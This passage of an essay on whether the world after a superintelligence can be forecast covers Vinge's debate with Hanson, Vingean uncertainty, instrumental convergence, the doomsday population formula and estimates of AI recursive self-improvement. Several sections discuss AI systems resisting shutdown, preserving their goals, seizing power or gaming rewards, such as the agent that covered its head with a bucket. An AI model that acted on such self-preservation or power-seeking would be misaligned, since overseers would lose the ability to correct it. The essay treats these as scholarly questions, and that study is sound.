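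Michael Lorrey, another participant, argued that the singularity is a horizon that nobody will ever reach, because people will see further ahead as they improve their own intelligence and will go on thinking of themselves as human. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to a person who became greater than human. He disliked the word "horizon" because it made the change sound like earlier ones, to which the human mind had been flexible enough to adapt. He compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. Calling the child an enhanced embryo is possible but leaves out most of what has happened. If Lorrey is right, the argument that lesser minds cannot predict greater ones applies to forecasters now but may not apply to their successors, who will be closer to the minds they are trying to predict.

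Vinge had no proof of the strong form, but his intuition still favoured it, so he kept it and offered the mild form as his minimum claim. He also conceded more than his critics had asked. Over the previous five or ten years, he wrote, he had found a more "level-headed view" of superhumanity increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. People are conscious of only a small part of their own thinking, and a superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. The part that makes decisions would not be very deep, but it would draw on an enormous amount of work beneath it.

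The concession makes such a creature easier to imagine but hardly easier to predict. Suppose an ordinary investor has a friend who is always right about which companies will fail. Anyone can understand why the investor wants to make money and why she takes her friend's advice, but nobody can predict which shares she will sell tomorrow without knowing what the friend will tell her.

On September 7, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked to use the word. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable" and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now are very difficult to envision. But Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind this.

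Vinge replied to Hanson that his position left the form of the posthuman world completely open, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because the mild form does make a claim about how well people will understand those changes. Whether people could comprehend a superintelligence stayed an open question. Mitchell Porter ended the selected posts by announcing that he had settled it by flipping a coin, and that a superintelligence would indeed be fundamentally incomprehensible.

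### The mind, its acts and the world it makes

Vinge's premise is about modelling a mind, but his conclusion is about forecasting events. With minds, as with earthquakes, it is possible to have understanding or prediction without the other. Predicting what a mind will do can also be separate from predicting what the world will be like after it acts. A dog whose owner is an accountant does not understand accountancy and cannot predict any figure she will enter, but on most evenings it can predict roughly when she will come home.

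The argument is strongest as a claim about understanding. If strongly superhuman minds exist, some of their thoughts will probably be too large or too strange for people to follow without a lot of help, though Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to doubt that all of those thoughts will be.

The argument also applies to the many particular acts that depend on the superior ability. For example, anyone who could fully describe a superhuman mind's next invention would already have invented it. Other acts may be easier to predict, especially if the forecaster knows the mind's goals.

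The argument establishes much less about the world as a whole, which depends on many things besides what its most intelligent inhabitants think. Vinge himself made forecasts about the world after the singularity. He did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. He had once suggested that people might be able to attain any goal they could state if someone could objectively measure success, though he accepted Nielsen's examples of clear goals that are unattainable. These forecasts may be wrong, but none of them requires a detailed model of a superhuman mind.

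Vinge's argument still justifies wide margins of error, especially for large changes without precedent. A dog may know roughly when its owner will be home but have no idea that she has accepted a job abroad and will be leaving it with her sister. Forecasts that work without understanding tend to fail when something happens for new reasons, and the singularity is supposed to bring many new reasons at once.

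*Re: The Singularity* describes Vinge's worry as an inability to imagine the possibilities at all, rather than uncertainty about which will happen. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving people and reviving them later. A forecaster can allow for failures of imagination by reserving some probability for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Someone who reserves 40% still has 60% to divide among the outcomes people have thought of, and may have good grounds for dividing it unevenly. The strong form follows only if the reserved share is close to 100%, or if the forecaster has no grounds for thinking any of those outcomes more likely than another, and the examples of the goldfish and the fast dog do not show either.

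## What can be predicted about agents smarter than the forecaster

An amateur playing chess against a world champion can predict that the champion will win without being able to predict the champion's next move. Yudkowsky agrees with Vinge that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. If the amateur could predict every move, he could make those moves himself and would play as well as the champion. But Yudkowsky thinks the amateur still knows something about how the game will go. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, uses the term for this combination of doubt about a smarter agent's actions and confidence about their result.

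Chess ratings put a number on the confidence. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with rating $R_A$ who meets one with rating $R_B$ has an expected score of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An 800-point lead is roughly the gap between a world champion and a good club player. The exponent is then −2, and the champion's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The amateur knows this before the game starts, but he knows far less about the moves. Even if he could guess each one correctly half the time, his chance of guessing all forty of the champion's moves in a game would be about one in a trillion.

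The figure of 0.99 comes from the results of earlier games and requires no theory of how the champion thinks. Forecasters have no such record for a superintelligence acting in the world, so they need some other reason to believe that it will get what it wants.

Uncertainty about an intelligent opponent also differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose a forecaster is playing against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and assigns a probability to each of its possible moves. Arbital describes a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The forecaster expects the same moves from both programs on each turn. But a move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, whereas if Deep Blue makes it he should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue rated that move above all the others. A forecaster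 with unlimited computing power could calculate the chance of each result from the chances of the moves. People cannot, so they have to judge the likely result partly from what they know about the opponent's aim.

### What the forecaster has to know

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict a single turn. He has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city, but he does not need to know where in the city they start.

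This kind of forecast works even for systems without intelligence. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, nobody can say when the heating will come on next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and how many visitors warm the room. But the temperature will still be about 20°C. The thermostat and the driver both correct for whatever pushes them off course, so a forecaster who knows the target can ignore most disturbances.

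A forecaster who is wrong about an agent's goal will predict badly, and the error grows with the agent's skill. In one variant of chess, for example, each player tries to lose all of his pieces. A spectator who doesn't know which game he is watching can predict that the stronger player will probably get what he wants, but not whether he will try to checkmate his opponent or lose his own pieces. The forecaster also needs to know what counts as success, which the rules of chess define exactly but a goal like "make people happy" leaves open. Someone who knew that a superintelligence had this goal would still have to find out how it measures happiness and whether it counts people who do not exist yet.

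A forecast based on an agent's goal can be correct, but it is only as detailed as the goal. An amateur chess player who is sure of losing to a stronger opponent playing Black still can't predict where the rooks will end up, because an enormous number of final positions count as a win for Black.

Knowing agents' goals helps much less with prediction when the agents are equally capable and competing. Under Elo's formula, two players with the same rating each have an expected score of 0.5, however much stronger they both are than the spectator. Competition may also produce a result nobody wanted, as when two petrol stations on the same road cut their prices until neither makes a profit. An economist might have predicted the low prices, but only by using a theory of competition as well as the owners' aims.

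A superintelligence would have no advantage in very simple settings. Arbital points out that a smarter player cannot do better where people already know the best play. Any careful adult can force a draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence.

### From values to worlds

Bostrom applied this reasoning to the whole future in Hanson's 1998 debate. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. The minds will then have the technology to make the world match their values. To predict the later world, he argued, forecasters should therefore ask what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence is built. Each plausible value has its own end state, in which the world contains as much as possible of what that value favours. Bostrom expected history to enter a "track"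 towards one of these states and follow it to the end, and he called this the track hypothesis.

The hypothesis lets a forecaster list possible futures and assign them unequal probabilities. But it depends on the builders instilling the values they intended, on those values staying the same, and on one set of values prevailing.

Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Small mistakes of this kind have turned out to be common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) collects several examples. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and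 Thorstad doubts that more capable ones, which understand much about human morals, will go wrong badly enough to cause catastrophe. That may be so, but the track hypothesis requires more than the absence of catastrophe, because a mind that pursues a slightly wrong value to the extreme may produce an outcome very different from the one its makers intended.

Bostrom was confident that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a "worthy" goal. He considered a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches plausible, except that nobody would want to build it. The usual argument for why values would stay stable is that an agent that wants benches will foresee that fewer will be made if it stops wanting them, so it will protect that desire.

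*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects this argument on the grounds that an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. A reader who replied on LessWrong suspected that this was a debate over words. He feared agents that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would refuse a drug that made him enjoy killing, because he cares now about the people he would kill later. The reply seems right about agents with that sort of concern for the future, but whether a superintelligence would have it depends on how people build it, not on how rationality is defined.

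Dealings with others could also give an agent a reason to change its goals. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that alters itself to always choose to honour contracts, so that other agents will be more willing to make deals with it. Max More argued in 1998 that even a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. If several powerful minds with different values have to bargain, they may settle on a world that none of them would have chosen and that is therefore not on Bostrom's list.

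### Aims that serve almost any goal

Bostrom later proposed a forecast that does not require knowing an agent's final goals. In 2012 he argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that some aims help with so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists these aims as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, enhancing one's cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of π has a reason to gather as much computing hardware as it can. In Arbital's example, engineers who found superconducting cables inside an alien machine could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

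Thorstad finds a gap in Bostrom's inference from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same objection about self-preservation. Staying alive may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole, as with a parent who would die to save a child. Thorstad adds that it also matters how far an agent pursues something, since most people want some money but very few try to rule the world.

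In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues argued mathematically that agents with most goals avoid being switched off because it closes off their options. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can shut down, go into a room on the left or go into a room on the right. Shutting down leads to one final state, the left room offers a choice of two, and the right room offers a choice of three. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals treats each of the six states as equally likely to be its favourite. The agent then has a 1/6 probability of shutting down, a 1/3 probability of going left and a 1/2 probability of going right.

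Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 95 of the 100 states, the same reasoning gives a 95% chance that the agent will go there. It is much more plausible that counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour than that people can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Like any uninformed guess, the calculation depends on how somebody has divided up the possibilities. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on those it would have if someone shuffled its rewards.

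In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were random, and answers without counting states. He finds that the agent would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later. He finds no such leaning towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

The leanings can be slight. Suppose an agent chooses between three acts. One has a guaranteed outcome, and each of the other two tosses a fair coin between two further outcomes, making five different outcomes in all. If the value the agent places on each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the guaranteed act is its best choice about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no leaning. The value of a coin toss is the average of two outcomes, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of a single outcome.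 The guaranteed act is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a more favourable result. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, and it can bring about other outcomes too. Free information never puts an agent at a disadvantage, because the agent can ignore it. Survival and information are therefore useful for almost any goal, setting aside what the agent must give up to get them.

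Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can then predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. With ten possible outcomes, the agent in his proof can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should rule that one out, which guarantees an outcome it is happy with. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome to 1/4, because ruling out another would leave it at only 1/9. A forecaster therefore has to know something about the agent's goals to say which option gives it more of the power it wants.

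Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find such power tempting, and a superintelligence may have a chance of getting it. Scruples could still hold it back, because a world in which it seized power is a different outcome from one in which people freely gave it power, and seizing power rules out the second.

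Sharadin (2024) concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give people no reason to be scared of AI. The critics mainly address whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but their objections also matter for forecasting. If they are right, the future may be safer than Bostrom feared but harder to foresee, because forecasters lose some of the few predictions that did not depend on an agent's goals. A modest version of the thesis seems to survive. In this version, agents will tend, other things being equal, to stay in existence, learn what they can with little effort and keep their options open. The strong form of the unpredictability claim rules out even these predictions, but they give little guidance about what agents will do when other things are not equal.

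### Limits that bind any mind

Some limits apply to an agent whatever its goals and however rational it is. Nielsen's examples include the rule against copying unknown quantum states and the speed of light. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and several reasons to think it isn't.

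The speed of light would limit how very fast minds could communicate. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. A person on the telephone hardly notices such a delay, but to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, it would feel like more than 18 hours. Two such minds on opposite sides of the planet could exchange messages, but they would have to be much closer together to hold a conversation.

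Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space as a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He guessed that most goals would give it some use for more matter and energy, and it could not expand faster than light to collect them. A century after it started, the sphere's radius could be no more than 100 light years. This prediction led Bostrom to disagree with Vinge, who had suggested that people see no alien civilisations because advanced ones are too weird to interact with.

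Mathematics also limits what a smarter agent could do. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out a circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A short description can specify a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ components, which is more than 10³⁰. Mathematicians have proved that the time an ordinary computer program needs to solve every case must grow faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, though this was widely believed rather than proved. He argued that in practice no machine would have enough time and space to solve even fairly small cases.

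A proof that a problem is computationally hard concerns its hardest cases, so a superintelligence might still solve the cases it cares about or find answers that are good enough. The known laws of physics also allow an enormous variety of societies. The speed of light, for example, doesn't determine whether people will have jobs or who will own the land they live on. Computational and physical limits probably provide the most secure forecasts anyone can make about the world after the singularity, but these forecasts are almost useless for practical decisions such as whether to train as an accountant.

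### Economics with new kinds of people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tried to forecast the ordinary parts of life with standard social science. The book assumes one new technology, the emulation of particular human brains on computers, and uses economics and other established fields to work out what would follow once these emulations, or "ems", are cheap. This very long conditional forecast does not depend on guessing an em's final goals, because an em begins with the mind of the person it copies.

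For example, Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of keeping an em running. An employer who needs another good lawyer today has to find someone who has spent years in training. With ems, the employer could copy an existing lawyer. If a copy cost $10 a day to run and lawyers earned $500 a day, copying would be very profitable, and people would keep doing it until competition pushed pay down towards $10. Hanson also expects most ems to live in a few very dense cities, where fast minds would lose less time to communication delays.

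Hanson thinks that an economy of ems might double in size every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year. In the 1998 emails from Finney and colleagues, he had estimated that output might double every two years, or grow about 41% a year, if computing power kept growing at its existing pace and came to dominate the economy. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions, but the large gap between them is a reason to be cautious about both.

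The method is strongest where the new minds are most like people. Vinge thought that uploads of the most conservative kind would be only weakly superhuman, so even if the book's forecasts proved correct, they would not show that anyone can forecast strongly superhuman minds. Ems also might not stay humanlike for long. Hanson accepted in 1998 that uploads would begin to modify themselves. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator in that debate, expected the idea of a fixed identity to become obsolete and imagined "chains of systems creating each other for sequences of purposes". A theory of wages assumes workers who want to be paid and last long enough to spend the money, so it is hard to say what it would predict about such chains.

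Other artificial minds may also become important before emulations do. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but companies have built capable AI systems by training them on text and other data. If those systems take over most human work first, Hanson's forecasts about the habits and friendships of ems may never be tested. His argument about wages would be less affected, because it depends on workers being cheap to copy, not on their having human minds.

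## The argument from accelerating change

Another argument for the unpredictability claim is that an intelligence explosion would break past trends, so forecasts that extend them would fail. People often forecast this way. For example, a planner who has seen traffic grow by 2% a year for decades will probably allow for another 2% next year.

This argument depends only on how quickly things change, not on whether humans can understand the minds involved. It would apply equally to uploads who think like ordinary people but a thousand times faster. Someone could accept everything Hanson said about comprehending superhuman minds and still find the argument convincing.

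The argument's weak point is its assumption that forecasters have only trends to go on. Suppose a doctor in a small town hears that a factory with 2,000 workers will open in the spring. She shouldn't extrapolate from last year's patient numbers, but she can predict that her waiting room will fill up because she knows what brings patients in. Hanson's forecast about the wages of ems also relies on causes rather than trends. A broken trend is a serious problem mainly for forecasters who don't know what caused the trend or didn't expect it to break.

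### Growth that reaches infinity

When a quantity grows exponentially, it grows by the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2, \qquad x = \frac{1}{k(T-t)}$$

where k is a constant and T is the date at which x becomes infinite. The easiest way to see why this happens is to follow 1/x, which falls by k every year. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.01, then 1/x falls from 1 to 0 in 100 years, so T is 100. The table compares this with exponential growth that also starts at 1% a year.

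| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |

Every doubling of the exponential takes about 69 years. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 50 years, its second 25 and its third 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. But after 20 years the curves are only about 2% apart, and a forecaster with rough data could easily mistake one for the other.

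No population or economy can be infinite, so the real quantity must stop following the hyperbola before year 100. The formula is useless after that year, giving −100 for year 101. Like Newton's formula at the centre of the Earth, it is being applied outside the range in which it works. A forecaster can infer from the infinity that something will stop or change the growth by year 100, and then has to find out what. That may be difficult, but the mathematics does not make the world unknowable at T.

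### The doomsday formula

The best-known formula of this kind reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published it in the journal Science as a model of world population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. The three researchers suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then be better at keeping itself alive, and its growth rate would rise. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

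$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%, over nearly two thousand years. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his day, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

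The fitted date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the years in which world population passed several round numbers. Here they are beside the formula's values for the start of each year:

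| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| about 1800 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 |

For decades after 1960, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", also in Science. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), population fell below the formula's figure around 1993.

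The formula's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. Under the formula, the annual growth rate in per cent is 99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday. In 1963 that came to about 1.6%. The actual rate that year was about 2.3%, the highest ever, and afterwards it declined while the formula's rate kept climbing. From late 1983 the formula required growth above that 1963 peak. So when Umpleby's article appeared, the total population still seemed to fit the formula, but its growth rate had been falling for more than twenty years.

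Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. This is impossible because human pregnancies last nine months. The formula gives about 60 trillion people on the day before the population becomes infinite, or one for every two square metres of land. The actual population at that time was about 8.3 billion.

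Experts who spoke to Popular Science disagreed about how foreseeable the failure was. Cohen said that in 1960 "nobody knew" growth was about to peak. The economic demographer Dean Spears said there had never been any reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. The boom had come mostly from more children surviving, but death rates can only fall so far, and parents tend to have fewer children when most survive. Academics who wrote to Science at the time called the prediction "ridiculous".

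Both men may be right, because it is possible to know why growth must slow down without knowing the year in which it will. But the case is stronger evidence against the trend-breaking argument than for it. Extrapolation failed badly when the trend broke, but people who understood the causes of population growth had good grounds to reject the formula. The break also led to slower growth, which made the later population easier to foresee than the one the formula predicted.

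Von Foerster and colleagues partly hedged their forecast. Under their title they wrote that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", a condition that turned out false. They recommended making it false by cutting the average family to just above two children, and in 1962 they published a sequel about the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". They were less guarded in the text of the original paper, where they held "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and wrote that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

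### Other curves through the same history

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) instead fits world output over two million years to a series of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode follows industry and the pattern holds, the economy might double in days. Hanson said the data are only weak evidence for this, which seems right, since three modes include only two jumps in growth rate.

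Hanson's curve and von Foerster's hyperbola both describe the past fairly well. But the hyperbola reaches infinity on a fixed date, while Hanson's curve never does and allows a long period of steady growth between jumps. A forecaster can't tell from history alone which curve to extend.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added random shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth. The shocks push the world economy onto a faster or slower path, and their effects carry forward, so the model produces a range of possible dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. This is a better kind of forecast than a single date because it includes a margin of error. But it still assumes that whatever drove growth for twelve thousand years will continue to do so, and that assumption failed in the 1960s.

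In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He asked whether computing could replace the other inputs to production. If it can, growth should accelerate as computing gets cheaper. If it can't, the parts of the economy that computers do not improve will limit overall growth. Signs such as faster productivity growth should appear before a singularity of this kind, and on most of his tests it was not near. His data predate current AI systems, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer data.

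Scott Alexander (2019) argued in *1960* that the loop between population and invention stopped working when population growth slowed, because extra wealth no longer led to more inventors. He suggested that AI could repair the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

### Whether improvements get harder

A self-improvement loop speeds up only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. Hanson objected in the 1990s that people make the easiest improvements first, so a machine that has become better at research will also face harder research problems. Thorstad develops this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The usual evidence comes from computer chips. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that doubling a chip's density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

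Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the dispute into a measurable condition. They use A for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train an AI system of a given ability. They then ask about an elasticity, the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases further improvement per year when the number of researchers and the supply of chips are held fixed.

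If the elasticity is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as x grows. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth rate gradually falls toward zero. In the hyperbolic example above, the elasticity is 2. With an elasticity of one half and the same starting conditions, x would reach only 2.25 after 100 years, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth.

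In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1. Estimates for software and AI also fall short when people do all the research. Hanson and Thorstad therefore seem to be right about how research has gone so far. The reply is that AI adds a second route. Better algorithms make more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' notation, growth accelerates by itself if

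$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the old effect of efficiency on further improvement. The other two measure how much AI capability (C) helps research and how much efficiency raises capability. If the old effect is 0.5, the product of the other two must exceed 0.5 for the process to accelerate. The process can accelerate even as improvements get harder, provided the extra help grows faster than the difficulty. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but whether one would follow depends on these numbers.

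The numbers can also change over time. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a small case of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Claude wrote more of the code, the human reviewers became the bottleneck.

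Shortages of chips or data could stop the loop too, although a company whose AI earns more can buy more of both. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low ones. Some early evidence fits this comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models contributed little.

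### The loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether AI research has begun to accelerate by itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year, so they assumed that a given percentage of extra effort brings the same percentage of extra efficiency. On their estimates, research would then accelerate by itself only if each additional point on the index made it about 15% more productive.

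Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when its effect on productivity was unclear and may have been zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold of 15%. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high.

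This is only a little reassuring, because the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The same work cites another estimate, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the engineers' 9% would be enough. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the benefit of each extra point is increasing.

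More direct measurements show AI doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published study and must reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite other figures from Anthropic. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, the Claude models of 2025 made the better decision half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

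The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. All these figures come from companies that sell the systems, and several measure inputs to research rather than its results. Eight times as much code may contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas, and an expensive agent may be working on something unimportant.

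*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a self-improvement loop using a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from epidemiology. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. The model implies that this can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be fast without it. The speed of progress would then be a poor guide to whether a loop has started, just as the population total was a poor guide to the process behind it.

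Forecasters have already put probabilities on the break itself. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, so the estimates don't conflict, and people will soon be able to check whether either happened.

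Even if AI research accelerates, other trends may continue for some time. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration would probably be limited to fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer. They expect slower progress in messier work and cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A forecast that extends the trend in hospital staffing might therefore hold for years, though a similar forecast for mathematical discoveries might be wrong within months.

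## How the claim differs from ordinary uncertainty about the future

The claim that the future after a singularity cannot be forecast adds something to ordinary uncertainty only if people could otherwise predict something about the distant future. Nobody in 1990 could have described the world of 2026 in much detail, even though no superhuman intelligence emerged in between. If forecasts twenty or thirty years ahead are already worthless, a singularity in thirty years would not make them any worse.

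### How far ahead people can see

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that writers who think such forecasting is possible tend to list a few old predictions that came true, while writers who think it impossible tend to list a few that failed badly. A proper experiment would require asking many forecasters many questions and waiting at least ten years for the answers.

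Short-range forecasting is much easier to study. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of possible geopolitical events, generally between a month and a year ahead. The organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded very easy ones. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team.

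Tetlock had already studied somewhat longer spans in a project of almost twenty years, which he reported in 2005. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts rated three possible outcomes of an event on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be, for example, that a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Most of the questions looked one, three or five years ahead.

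In Tetlock's study of forecasting, experts in a subject struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and they often failed to beat a simple rule that extended past frequencies. People sometimes cite the study as proof that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock says it did not show that and had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

Tetlock had, however, asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 some longer-range questions, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions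 and border changes. The table gives the average Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The "base rate" columns give the scores for always forecasting the rate at which such changes actually happened over that span, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
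|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
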